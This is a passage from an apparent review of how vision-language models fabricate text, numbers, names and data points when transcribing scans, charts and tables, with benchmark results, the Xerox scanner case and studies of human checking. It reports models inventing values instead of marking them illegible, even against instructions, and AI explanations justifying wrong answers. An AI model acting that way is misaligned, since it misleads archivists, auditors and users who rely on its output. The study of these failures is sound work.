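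On clean text with altered letters, CER rose more for every VLM than for either traditional program in the same language. In the harshest condition, it rose by 12.6 to 42.5 percentage points for VLMs in Greek and by 10.6 to 26.2 in Arabic. This condition rearranged letters throughout the text, so it was much more severe than FaithC4.

When VLMs misread a word in the real scans, they were more likely than the traditional OCR engines Tesseract and Kraken to replace it with another real word. Real words made up 27.2% of the VLMs' misread words in Greek and 44.5% in Arabic, compared with 21.2% and 34.3% for Tesseract and 17.1% and 21.9% for Kraken. Traditional OCR therefore also produces a fair number of plausible errors.

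#### How much each token depended on the image

To compare token probabilities with and without the page, Karamolegkou and colleagues calculated an image gain for each token:

image gain = log p(token | image, prompt, text so far) − log p(token | prompt, text so far)

A gain of zero means that the token was equally probable with or without the image. The table gives the median gain for errors where the letter is right but an accent or similar mark is wrong, and for errors where the model has written a different word.

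| Model | Greek, wrong mark | Greek, wrong word | Arabic, wrong mark | Arabic, wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.40 | 0.17 | 4.44 | 3.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.88 | 2.04 | 2.31 | 1.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.30 | 1.97 | 3.46 | 2.50 |

With natural logarithms, a gain of 0.17 means the image made the token only about 1.2 times as probable. Wrong Greek words from olmOCR-2 were nearly as likely without the page, as one would expect if they came from the language prior. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image made wrong Greek words about seven times as probable, so something on the page must have prompted them. In Arabic, wrong words depended less on the image than wrong marks did in all three models, but Karamolegkou and colleagues describe this difference without testing it.

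A low gain does not reliably indicate an error, because much correct text is easy to predict. Correct Greek tokens from Qwen3-VL-8B had a median gain of 0.45, lower than the median for either kind of error. Software that flagged every low-gain token would flag a lot of accurate transcription.

#### Remedies that reversed between languages

If models depend too little on the image, one remedy is to favour tokens that the image makes more probable. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried two methods of this kind. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) compares each token's score for the clean image with its score for a version full of noise:

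new score = 2 × score with clean image − score with noisy image

M3ID makes a similar comparison with no image at all. The researchers also tried blocking every token outside the expected script and having Qwen3-VL-8B correct the finished transcription without seeing the page. The table shows the change in median CER in percentage points, with negative numbers indicating improvement.

| Method | Qwen3-VL-2B, Greek | Qwen3-VL-2B, Arabic | Qwen3-VL-8B, Greek | Qwen3-VL-8B, Arabic |
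|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +0.25 | −2.95 | +0.13 | −0.50 |
| M3ID | −1.06 | +7.76 | −1.73 | +2.91 |
| Blocking other scripts | +74.7 | +0.09 | +62.1 | +0.11 |
| Correction without the page | −0.28 | +0.87 | −0.02 | +2.38 |

A method that helps on one collection may not help on another. M3ID improved results in Greek but worsened them in Arabic, while VCD helped only in Arabic. The script may not explain the difference, because the models read whole pages in Greek but single lines in Arabic.

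Blocking other scripts failed in Greek partly because it left Qwen3-VL-2B with only 769 usable tokens, compared with 4,197 in Arabic. The number of tokens isn't the whole explanation, though, because DeepSeek-OCR's character error rate rose by 12.0 points in Greek, the smallest increase among the five VLMs, but by 79.2 points in Arabic.

Correcting the transcriptions without seeing the page improved the output of four of the seven systems in Greek but worsened that of six of the seven in Arabic. It did the most damage to Kraken, the most accurate Arabic system, whose median character error rate (CER) rose by 4.5 points from about 3%. The correcting model had few real errors to fix in Kraken's output and could not check its changes against the page.

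## Invented numbers in tables and charts

A misread digit is harder to spot than a misread letter because it nearly always produces another valid number, while a misread letter often produces a non-word that a reader or spelling checker can catch. The other letters of a word also usually help to identify a missing one, since perhaps ten thousand of the 11.9 million possible five-letter strings (26⁵) are English words. The other digits of a number are almost no help, because all 100,000 five-digit strings are possible numbers.

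Context narrows the range of likely values but seldom determines the exact digits. If a table lists monthly sales of 4,812, 4,967 and 5,103, the next figure probably starts with a 4 or a 5. The context gives no clue to the last two digits, so a model that guesses the others correctly will still get the whole number right only about one time in a hundred. This is consistent with the DocHallu test, in which models fabricated numbers at a higher rate than words. Totals are an exception because they must agree with the items above them.

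Misreading 4,812 as 4,813 raises the character error rate as much as misreading it as 9,812, although the first reading is off by 1 and the second by 5,000.

### Four operations behind a reported value

A hypothetical report gives visitor numbers for a city's libraries, in thousands. A table gives the North branch 47 in 2023 and 52 in 2024. A bar chart shows 2024 figures for other branches, with gridlines every 20. The East bar has "35" printed above it, the West bar ends about halfway between the gridlines at 40 and 60, and the Central branch has no bar. A user asks for the 2024 figures for all four branches.

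| Branch | What the software has to do | Answer the page supports | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | Read a printed label | 35 | 85, because a 3 resembles an 8 |
| North | Match a cell to its row and column | 52 | 47, from the 2023 column |
| West | Estimate a bar's height from the axis | About 50 | 70, or a too exact 51.7 |
| Central | Report that there is no value | None | 44, a typical figure for a branch |

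The user may receive a single column containing 35, 52, 51.7 and 44, with no sign that the model read the first two numbers, estimated the third and invented the last.

The 85 is a recognition error, and the 44 is gap-filling. The 47 appears on the page, but the page does not support the claim that North had 47,000 visitors in 2024. That reading counts as fabricated for the same reason as context leakage, in which a model returns a word from elsewhere on the page. The 51.7 is harder to classify.

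### Correct numbers in the wrong cells

In *From Diagnosis to Correction*, Xiao, Qu and colleagues (2026) distinguish text errors, such as misread characters, from structural errors, such as omitted or misaligned cells. They ran four models on real tables, compared the output with the images by hand, and assembled 916 tables of the kinds that caused trouble. Of these, 331 are labelled for text errors, 307 for structural errors, and 278 for difficult conditions, such as faint print or very large tables. Each table has one label. If a missing cell also removed its text, the annotators labelled the error structural. The researchers chose the tables for their difficulty, so these counts do not show how common each error is in ordinary work.

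Their main measure, TEDS, treats a table as a tree of rows and cells and compares the model's tree with the correct one:

TEDS = 100 × (1 − edits needed / size of the larger tree)

A second version of TEDS, called TEDS-S, ignores the text in the cells. The best parser, MinerU2.5-Pro, scored 89.73 on structure alone and 85.03 with the text included. It lost about 10 points to structural errors and another 4.7 to wrong text. The same parser scored 93.42 on the tables in OmniDocBench.

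TEDS penalizes wrong digits only lightly. In a table with ten rows and ten columns, one wrong digit in a five-digit number counts as a fifth of a cell error, which lowers the score by about 0.2 points. A table that scores 99 could therefore contain several seriously wrong figures.

Many position errors are small shifts. *TABVERSE*, a 2026 test of table understanding, suggests that models often confuse header rows with body rows when they read tables from images. *INDOTABVQA* (2026), which uses Indonesian documents, reports that models invent more relationships between cells when a table has no borders. Without borders, a model must infer the columns from alignment alone.

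*WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 928 questions about 402 screenshots, scans and photographs of tables from the web. For nearly all the models analysed, most errors came from finding the wrong cell or misreading the right one, rather than from reasoning about the values. In a separate test with 2,489 cells from 50 spreadsheet images, accuracy was generally highest near the top left and fell towards the lower right, perhaps because cells there are farther from their headings.

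### Estimates and false precision

He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, rendered 50 charts with and without printed values to compare reading with estimation. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, for each chart's whole data table, its average error was 1.3% with printed values and 7.2% without. The model produced the correct rows and columns for 194 of 200 other charts.

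An average error of 7.2% could mean that every value is off by about 7%, or that one value in fourteen is completely wrong. He and colleagues describe both poor estimates and failures closer to fabrication. On line charts, models smoothed over sharp, visible spikes or repeated the same value. When a bar had zero height, they copied or interpolated a value from neighbouring bars.

An estimate can be close to the true value and still be more precise than the image justifies. Suppose the gridlines at 40 and 60 in the library chart are 40 pixels apart, so one pixel represents 0.5 on the axis (20/40). If the model can locate the top of the West bar to within four pixels, the image supports any value from 48 to 52, or "about 50". An answer of 51.7 lies in that range, but the image gives no reason to prefer it to 49.2. The gridlines would have to be 200 pixels apart for one pixel to represent 0.1.

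Whether the extra digits are fabricated depends on how the software presents them. If the model would still return 51.7 for a slightly lower bar, the ".7" is not based on anything in the image, just like letters guessed under a sticker. The figure may still be closer to the truth than 50, and the software can present it as an estimate without misleading readers, for example as "51.7, estimated, range 48 to 52". A bare "51.7" suggests that the value was printed above the bar, so its last digit is best treated as fabricated even when the estimate is good.

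*Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) proposes estimating such ranges by extracting the same chart several times, taking the median for each cell, and using the spread between runs as a measure of uncertainty. If five runs gave 48, 49, 51.7, 52 and 53, the median would still be 51.7, but the spread would show that the decimal is unreliable. A narrow spread is less informative, because a model that always reads a bar five units too high has no spread.

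### Questions about missing data

*CHARTHAL* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do when asked for information that a chart doesn't contain. The charts came from CharXiv, which OpenAI also used for its missing-image test. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote questions and answers, and human annotators discarded or corrected them, leaving 1,062 questions.

| Relation to the chart | Descriptive | Reasoning | Open-ended | Total |
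|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 56 | 99 | 114 | 269 |
| Missing information | 151 | 105 | 88 | 344 |
| False premise | 76 | 54 | 80 | 210 |
| Answerable | 100 | 64 | 75 | 239 |

The 344 questions about missing information are the most relevant to invented values. Each fits the chart's topic but asks about a detail, such as a year or category, that the chart does not include. To pass a descriptive or reasoning question, a model had to say the information was absent and not guess. On open-ended questions, it could also speculate if it made its uncertainty clear.

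GPT-4o gave each response a score of 1 or 0. The table shows the percentage of responses that passed for each of the 15 models at its default settings.

| Model | Missing information | Answerable | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.77 | 50.63 | 54.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.62 | 58.58 | 49.34 |
| GPT-4o | 36.92 | 53.97 | 32.49 |
| GPT-5 | 30.81 | 67.78 | 34.37 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 28.49 | 36.82 | 24.95 |
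| InternVL2.5-78B | 26.45 | 41.84 | 21.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.29 | 47.28 | 25.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 25.29 | 44.35 | 23.92 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 21.80 | 43.51 | 19.40 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.99 | 79.92 | 27.02 |
| GPT-5-nano | 15.99 | 66.11 | 23.07 |
| o4-mini | 12.21 | 67.36 | 22.41 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 11.34 | 34.73 | 12.71 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 6.40 | 41.84 | 12.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.87 | 35.98 | 8.57 |

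GPT-5 failed 238 of the 344 questions about missing information. Setting its reasoning effort to high did not help, with a pass rate of 29.07%. GPT-5-mini did best on answerable questions but passed fewer than one in six of those about missing information, so being good at reading charts evidently does not make a model good at noticing when data is missing.

These scores don't measure how often models invent numbers, because a failed response might contain a made-up value or only a confident speculation about a trend, and the published results don't separate the two for each model. GPT-4o was also both a judge and one of the models tested. Wang and colleagues justify using a model as a judge by citing good agreement between such judges and people in other benchmarks.

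How often models answer unanswerable questions depends heavily on the prompt. The researchers gave models only the chart and the question, and did not tell them that some questions had no answer. On a separate set of unanswerable CharXiv questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly declined 1.4% of the time without being told this and 76.0% of the time when told. For the 7B model, the rate rose from 18.0% to 56.6%. Wang and colleagues argue that the instruction makes models too ready to decline. But every question in that comparison was unanswerable, so a model that always declined would have scored 100%. The results therefore can't show how often the instruction would make models decline questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

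A sensible question may itself encourage a model to answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a system declined only 26.2% of 80 questions after the researchers masked part of the image. It declined 43.3% when the image was extremely dark or blurred. The paper suggests that heavy blur signals a problem, whereas a partly masked image leaves the system fragments to reason from.

### Long lists of data points

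Extracting a whole scatter plot can require hundreds of estimates, and a model may keep producing values after they have stopped matching the image. In *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026) tested five models on 175 panels from biomedical papers and 300 synthetic charts with known data. The table gives results for the synthetic scatter plots. Distances are fractions of the axis range, and "artificial patterns" include copied series, repeated blocks of points and evenly spaced grids.

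| Model | Points within 2% of a real marker | Points within 5% | Outputs with artificial patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 98.7% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, trained on charts | 73.3% | 95.3% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4% | 95.9% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 55.0% | 83.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.2% | 75.8% | 19.5% |

Many points that miss at a 2% tolerance fall within 5%, so poor estimation probably explains much of the error. But on a crowded chart, even an invented point may land near a real marker. The researchers therefore left a rectangle empty in 60 of the plots. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported points inside the rectangle on 48 of the 60, and Qwen3.8 Flash reported 2,066 such points in total.

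After the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling GPT-5.6 Luna to return at least a given number of points, the number it placed in empty areas of the chart rose from 9 to 651. The minimum was accurate but included markers hidden behind others, so the model could not see every point it had to supply. A developer who adds such a minimum to make extractions more complete may get invented data instead. The output still has the correct format, so a check for missing fields or invalid numbers would accept it.

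Accuracy also falls as the list of points grows. On the real scatter plots, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's points near a marker fell from 61.4% in the first quarter of the output to 49.1% in the last. Incomplete human annotation explains part of this decline. The models also list points from left to right, so later points could be less accurate because the right side of the charts is harder to read. To test this, Goel and colleagues mirrored 100 synthetic single-series charts. Accuracy on the same points was 5.8 to 23.9 percentage points lower when they came late in the output.

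Splitting real plots into twelve tiles raised the share of annotated points that the specially trained model found from 48.0% to 66.6%, but did not improve the share of its points that were correct. The model also wrote points for 49 of 78 tiles that were completely white inside, although some of these points may reflect markers just beyond the edge.

### Charts and tables in damaged images

In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when images deteriorate. Their test, OCR-Robust, has 812 samples in two groups. One contains 482 documents, receipts, signs, handwritten notes and similar images, and the other contains 150 charts, 100 tables and 80 geometry diagrams. They applied glass blur, motion blur, warping, colour misalignment and artificial snow, each at three strengths, and tested 18 systems under all 15 conditions.

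They calculated three measures from the results:

average retention = mean of (accuracy in each condition / accuracy on clean images), with each ratio capped at 1

worst-case retention = lowest accuracy in any condition / accuracy on clean images

robustness index = ∛(clean accuracy × average retention × worst-case retention)

GPT-5.2, for example, correctly answered 71.82% of the questions about clean charts, tables and diagrams. Its average retention was 0.876 and its worst-case retention was 0.717, so its accuracy in the worst condition was about 51.5% (0.717 × 71.82). Its robustness index was ∛(0.7182 × 0.876 × 0.717), or 0.767.

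Across the systems, worst-case retention averaged 0.826 for documents and similar images but 0.676 for charts, tables and diagrams. Cheng and colleagues conclude that structured content is substantially more fragile. That is true of the worst conditions, but average retention differed much less, at about 0.94 and 0.91 respectively. Charts and tables therefore seem vulnerable to particular kinds of damage more than to damage in general. The researchers identify colour misalignment as one of the main causes, which makes sense for charts that distinguish their series by colour. They do not report the three types of structured content separately, so any one could account for much of the gap.

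OCR-Robust measures lost accuracy, so it counts misread labels and faulty arithmetic as well as invented values. The prompt also included a hint about the answer's format, such as a dollar sign followed by an integer, and an instruction to return only the answer. As in OpenAI's test with missing charts, this leaves models little room to say that a value is unreadable.

### What newer models have overcome

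Models have become much better at answering questions about dense, irregular tables. The table shows results from *WildTableBench*, published in May 2026. "Cell-level questions" include finding and copying particular cells.

| Model | Cell-level questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| o3 | 17.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.1% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.8% | 67.9% |

The near-total failure of GPT-4o and o3 on such images therefore no longer represents newer models, although Gemini 3 Pro still missed more than a third of the cell-level questions. In 2025, models already read printed chart labels and simple table layouts with few errors. GPT-5.6 Luna's results suggest that rough estimates from clean charts without labels are now reliable too, at least when the prompt does not demand a minimum number of points.

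Some newer models still struggle to recognise when a chart lacks the necessary data. *Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?* (2026) removed the segment containing the decisive dip from each spectrum. With low reasoning effort, a Luna model answered "undetermined" in all 16 cases when given the data as a table in nanometres, but in at most 3 of 16 when given a plot. It never gave that answer when the table used electronvolts.

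## Why people do not notice the errors

Many people who use a transcription never see the page it came from. They search it, copy a figure from it or feed it to other software. A simple argument suggests that they will miss most fabricated readings:

1. Someone who has only the text can catch an error only if something in the text looks wrong.
2. Fabricated readings usually look right, because a language model produced them and it favours words and numbers that fit.
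3. So most fabricated readings pass unnoticed.

Readers can sometimes notice a fabricated reading even when it has no spelling mistakes. They may know that a company had closed by 1975, or add up a column and find that the total is off. These checks require a fact from outside the text or a related number inside it. An order number or a name in a list often comes with neither, so an error there is easy to miss.

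Some fabrications are easy to notice. Nobody would trust a price repeated two hundred times, and most readers would stop at DeepSeek-OCR's sentence about the Internet running "like a sawmilling machine." But the typical fabrication looks normal. The broken output of traditional OCR at least works as a warning. On the imaginary receipt, a reader who saw "l/.Z5" would know to check the paper, but would have no such warning with "19.25".

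People also miss errors that are plain to see. Skilled readers often overlook a repeated "the" or a missing "to" when they read for meaning. Spelling checkers catch non-words such as "cuasal" but not "casual" in place of "causal", so a person has to notice that the sentence no longer makes sense. That check usually fails when a model invents a word, because the sentence still makes sense.

### The Xerox scanners

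Clean output can hide errors even without a language model. In July 2013, the German technology researcher David Kriesel discovered that Xerox office scanners were changing numbers. His *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes scanning a construction plan on a WorkCentre 7535 with OCR switched off, so the machine was only saving a picture. Some of the room areas, which were printed in small boxes on the plan, were wrong in the scan, although the digits were crisp and neatly placed. According to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*, one figure changed from 21.11 to 14.13. The WorkCentre 7535 made the same errors every time, while another model, the 7556, produced different wrong numbers on each of three runs.

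The cause was file compression. The scanner cut the page into small image segments, grouped those that looked alike, and saved one segment from each group to use in place of the others. If the software put a 6 in a group of 8s, the scan contained a perfect 8 where the paper had a 6. The file format, JBIG2, also allows a safer variant that stores the differences between each original segment and its replacement, so that software can restore the original. Kriesel concluded that Xerox had not stored these differences.

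He noticed the errors on the plan because a room labelled as about 22 square metres was next to a much larger one labelled as 14. In a cost table, a 65 had become an 85, which stood out because the figures in such tables normally rise from row to row. The scanned cost table had already been in use for several weeks. In both documents, the wrong number clashed with something else on the page, and one that happened to fit would have gone unnoticed. VLMs can also produce errors that fit, such as the invented receipt total, which agrees with the visible prices.

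When Kriesel reported the problem on 25 July, Xerox's support staff had never heard of it, but they reproduced it on their own machines. He published his findings about a week later, and they spread around the world. In its first statement, Xerox pointed to a notice next to the "normal" quality setting that "character substitution errors may occur with some originals", and recommended the factory setting, "higher". In its *Update on Scanning Issue* (2013), Xerox went further and assured customers that they would not see substituted characters at the factory settings.

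Two days after that assurance, Kriesel reproduced the errors at the "higher" setting and a resolution above the factory minimum. On 12 August, Xerox told him that it had found a software bug affecting all compression modes, as Kriesel reported in *Xerox scanning issue fully confirmed, indeed software bug*. The bug was eight years old, and hundreds of thousands of affected machines were in use. In a question-and-answer sheet the next day, Xerox (2013) still called substitution unlikely for normal office documents at the factory settings. The company associated the problem with small fonts, stray pixels and pages scanned several times. Kriesel replied that the problem also affected small characters that were perfectly readable on the original.

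Xerox released the first patches on 22 August. The PDF Association reports that Germany's information security office later banned this kind of pattern matching, effective 16 March 2015, under scanning rules that bind federal agencies. The ban includes the variant that stores the differences.

For eight years, a fault in very common machines altered figures without anyone publicly tracing it to the scanner, although some users had probably seen wrong digits before 2013 and blamed a typist. The affected scans were worse than a VLM's transcription in one respect, because the scanner altered the image itself and anyone who had thrown away the paper had lost the evidence. A VLM leaves the page image unchanged, so a reviewer can compare it with the transcription.

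### Comparing the text with the page

A plausible misreading is hard to notice without the image. Readers who have the image can compare the model's text with it, but experiments on data entry suggest that people do this kind of checking poorly.

Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011), in *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, planted errors in a spreadsheet of 680 entries and asked 38 students to correct it against the original paper sheets. One group compared the spreadsheet with the sheets by eye. Another watched the screen while a supervisor read the sheets aloud. The third retyped all the data, and the computer highlighted every mismatch between the two versions.

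| Method | Students | Average errors left in 680 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing by eye | 12 | 12.42 |
| Listening to the sheets read aloud | 7 | 1.14 |
| Typing the data again | 19 | 0.47 |

By these averages, checking by eye left about 26 times as many errors as double entry did. The groups were small, and with only seven students listening, the difference between reading aloud and checking by eye was not statistically significant. Johnson and colleagues don't give the number of errors they planted, so the share each group found is unknown.

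Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, found a similar gap among 195 students who each entered 30 data sheets. Checking by eye resulted in roughly 30 times as many errors as double entry (2,958% more) and was not significantly better than typing the data once. Because of these errors, two thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a standard measure of how consistently a questionnaire's items agree.

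Double entry works better than checking by eye because the software finds the mismatches. A reviewer comparing a page image and a transcription side by side is checking by eye, and has to find each mismatch unaided among hundreds of entries that match.

#### When the figure comes from an AI system

The students were checking data that people had typed. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) instead tested how people check figures that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the workers had to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, so they controlled the errors.

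Workers caught wrong digits 82% of the time, and values that belonged to another year or category in the table about 77% of the time. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the task's rules on which figures count, but catching these depends more on understanding than on reading. Each worker saw only ten tables, and the scores come from seven of them, four with errors. With so few examples, the differences between the percentages may reflect the particular tables.

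The workers achieved the 82% success rate under unusually favourable conditions. They had one figure to check and the table in front of them, and more than half of the scored statements were wrong. A reviewer of OCR output may have hundreds of figures to check, nearly all of them right, and will probably become less attentive.

The workers spent about as long on screens with a wrong value (54 seconds on average) as on screens with a correct one (55 seconds). Three wrong values in a row at the start did not make them more careful later, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptical ones.

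Beck and colleagues also required half of the workers to type the correct value whenever they rejected one. The extra effort made these workers less likely to reject values. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% for the other workers.

#### What the reviewer sees next to the answer

In March 2026, Irons, Cooper and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO compared three kinds of help for reviewers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, they asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were plausible but wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer.

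Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but it combines two abilities, accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Because 30% of the answers were wrong, the accuracy and acceptance rates together determine how often people accepted a wrong answer:

share of wrong answers accepted = ½ × [1 + (acceptance rate − accuracy) / 0.3]

The last column of the table gives the results of this calculation.

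| Help available | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Time per answer | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 45.8 seconds | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 64.7% | 33.0 seconds | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 25.4 seconds | about 60% |

People who saw the AI explanation accepted well over half of the wrong answers, and they were just as confident in their judgments as the other groups. The researchers had prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so the explanation was worse than an honest assessment would have been. Participants believed that a different AI had checked the answer. Most of the effect came from lists and summaries. For short answers such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate, so the results are weaker evidence about single figures than about longer passages.

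Even with the full article available, people accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers. Many of these were entirely different from the truth, such as "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland. The rate could be higher in ordinary work, because Irons and colleagues excluded responses from participants who never opened the article, and some reviewers in practice never look at the page.

#### How far the results apply to professionals

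Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The four that did not find bias all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and studies of this kind found much weaker evidence of bias overall.

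Students and online workers are probably worse reviewers than an archivist or accountant who has a reason to care whether the text is right. But expertise should help less with an invented order number than with an implausible diagnosis. Professional knowledge doesn't make one order number more likely than another, so an expert also has to check the digits against the document.

### The Berrutti archive

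The Berrutti Archive holds more than 3 million microfilmed pages, produced mainly under the Uruguayan military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Accuracy matters a great deal here because historians and human rights investigators use such archives to identify victims and reconstruct what the state did to them. The July 2026 study by Gardella and colleagues used 175 pages that Uruguay's national human rights institution had cleared for release. Most of the archive is typewritten reports, often with handwritten notes. The scans are pure black and white, with heavy noise and overlapping marks.

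Gardella and colleagues ran four traditional programs, ten OCR-specialised VLMs and three general-purpose VLMs. For privacy reasons, they used only models that can run on local computers, so the results do not cover the strongest commercial models. The table gives some of the character error rates (CER) and word error rates (WER).

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER | Mean WER |
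|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | General VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% | 15.12% |
| Qwen 3.6, ordinary mode | General VLM | 2.01% | 9.19% | 5.54% | 18.58% |
| Gemma 4 | General VLM | 3.27% | 10.06% | 9.40% | 24.29% |
| Surya-OCR | OCR-specialised VLM | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% | 19.13% |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | OCR-specialised VLM | 6.20% | 22.45% | 16.14% | 43.65% |
| docTR | Traditional | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% | 31.43% |
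| Tesseract | Traditional | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% | 41.21% |

In Gardella and colleagues' tests, VLMs consistently had lower median word error rates than traditional programs. They write this of error rates in general, but docTR, a traditional program, had a lower median character error rate than two of the VLMs and a lower mean character error rate than several.

DocTR and DeepSeek-OCR 2 got a similar proportion of characters wrong on a typical page, but docTR's errors were spread across many more words. Often only one character in a word was wrong, and about one word in four contained an error. A reader who sees errors that often can hardly forget that the text is unreliable. On a typical page from Qwen 3.6, about 95% of the words are right, so the reader has little reason to question the rest.

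#### Invented names and words

Gardella and colleagues then compared the transcriptions with the images and looked for recurring kinds of error. Besides adding names to legible lists, the VLMs replaced the names of people and countries with others. The substitute was usually of the same type as the original, so the sentence remained fluent, and in most of these cases the original was clearly legible. Such an error could make a transcription wrongly state that someone attended a meeting.

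The models also invented words for patches of film with no readable text. The researchers had told each model that accepted a free-form prompt not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" (Spanish for "illegible") for anything unreadable. Most of the models shown in their example wrote plausible words anyway. Different models produced different words for the same patch, which is good evidence that the words did not come from the film. The prompt also described the page as a typewritten document from the dictatorship, which may have helped the models produce words that suited the period.

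Fabrications usually look right, but Surya-OCR was an exception. When a word in a Spanish police report was ambiguous, it often output an English word, which would stand out to any reader.

This part of the study gives examples of each kind of error but no counts, so invented names could occur on one page in ten or one in a thousand. It also doesn't show whether Qwen 3.6, which has the best median score, invents names more or less often than the other models.

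### One wrong digit in 3,500 characters

Error rates cannot fill this gap, because they count every character equally. The next table gives invented examples for a page of 3,500 characters.

| Difference from the correct text | Character edits | CER |
|---|---|---|
| "1973" becomes "1978" | 1 | 0.03% |
| "Paraguay" becomes "Uruguay" | 3 | 0.09% |
| An extra line with the name "Juan Rodríguez" | 15 | 0.43% |
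| 60 missing accents | 60 | 1.71% |

A page with a false date, a false country and a person not mentioned in the original would have a CER of about 0.54%, less than a third of Qwen 3.6's median. The page with 60 missing accents would have a much higher CER, although a Spanish reader could restore nearly all of them without looking at the image.

Averaging over many pages hides the false date even more. In reasoning mode, the few pages on which Qwen 3.6 failed badly account for most of its mean CER. For example, if nine pages in ten had a CER of 1.72%, the tenth would need a CER of about 96% to produce the mean of 11.17%. Gardella and colleagues found that models skipped large portions of the text on some pages and got stuck in repetition loops on others, often those with long rows of dots.

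It is easy to spot a transcription that repeats itself or stops halfway, though a missing paragraph in the middle may go unnoticed. The failures that raise the mean error most are therefore often the ones people would notice, while a changed name hardly affects the mean or the median.

### Fewer errors, but harder to see

The same figures support a strong counterargument. VLMs make far fewer errors on a typical page, and a system with fewer errors may leave fewer unnoticed ones even if each error is harder to spot:

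unnoticed errors = total errors × share that people miss

If a VLM makes a fifth as many errors as a traditional program, it leaves fewer unnoticed errors unless people are at least five times as likely to miss each one.

A rough calculation suggests that VLMs produce fewer wrong but real words than Tesseract does. If real words made up the same share of misread words on the median Berrutti page as in the Greek editions that Karamolegkou and colleagues tested, Qwen 3.6 would produce about 1.4 wrong but real words per hundred (5.01 × 0.272), and Tesseract about 6.3 (29.63 × 0.212). Even if all of Qwen's errors were real words, it would produce 5.0 per hundred, still fewer than the estimate for Tesseract.

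The calculation favors VLMs because many of Tesseract's real-word errors will not fit the sentence, whereas a VLM's usually will, and because the garbled words around Tesseract's errors put the reader on guard. A count of real words also leaves out numbers and most surnames, where nearly any wrong reading looks possible and a VLM's advantage could be smaller. Gardella and colleagues propose marking the names, dates and identifiers in the correct text and scoring them separately, but have not yet done so.

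Garbled text can also hide errors, because people notice it only when they read it. If Tesseract garbles a victim's surname, a relative who searches the archive for that name will not find the page or any sign that it exists. A VLM that copies the surname correctly lets the relative find the page, even if it invents another name further down the list.

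## What goes wrong when documents are processed in bulk

Companies that receive thousands of invoices a day and archives with millions of pages cannot have someone read every document. Their software sends most transcriptions straight to a database or search index, so a fabricated reading can trigger a payment or distort search results before anyone has looked at the page.

### One invented invoice number

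Wang and colleagues found that when an invoice had no visible number, Gemini-3-Pro often made up a plausible one instead of leaving the field empty.

1. The company scans the paper invoice, and a VLM extracts the seller, date, amount and other fields. It invents the invoice number "2026-0417".
2. The software stores this number in a database column with thousands of real ones. Nothing in the column marks it as different.
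3. When the emailed copy arrives, the model invents another number, "INV-1043". The accounting software looks for an earlier invoice with the same seller and number, finds none, and accepts the copy as a new invoice.
4. The company pays the plumber twice.
5. At the end of the year, an auditor receives a spreadsheet without the page images. The two rows could easily be two jobs at the same price.

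The wording of a prompt can make a model more or less likely to fabricate a value. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) includes a prompt with instructions to return each value exactly as printed and omit absent fields, which should discourage invented numbers. But the prompt also includes a note that the amount due "often equals gross", so a model might copy the gross total into that field when the invoice doesn't state an amount due.

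*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) treats a value that appears nowhere in the source as the strongest sign of fabrication. In the plumber's case, software could have searched the page for "2026-0417" at the first step, but the auditor no longer can.

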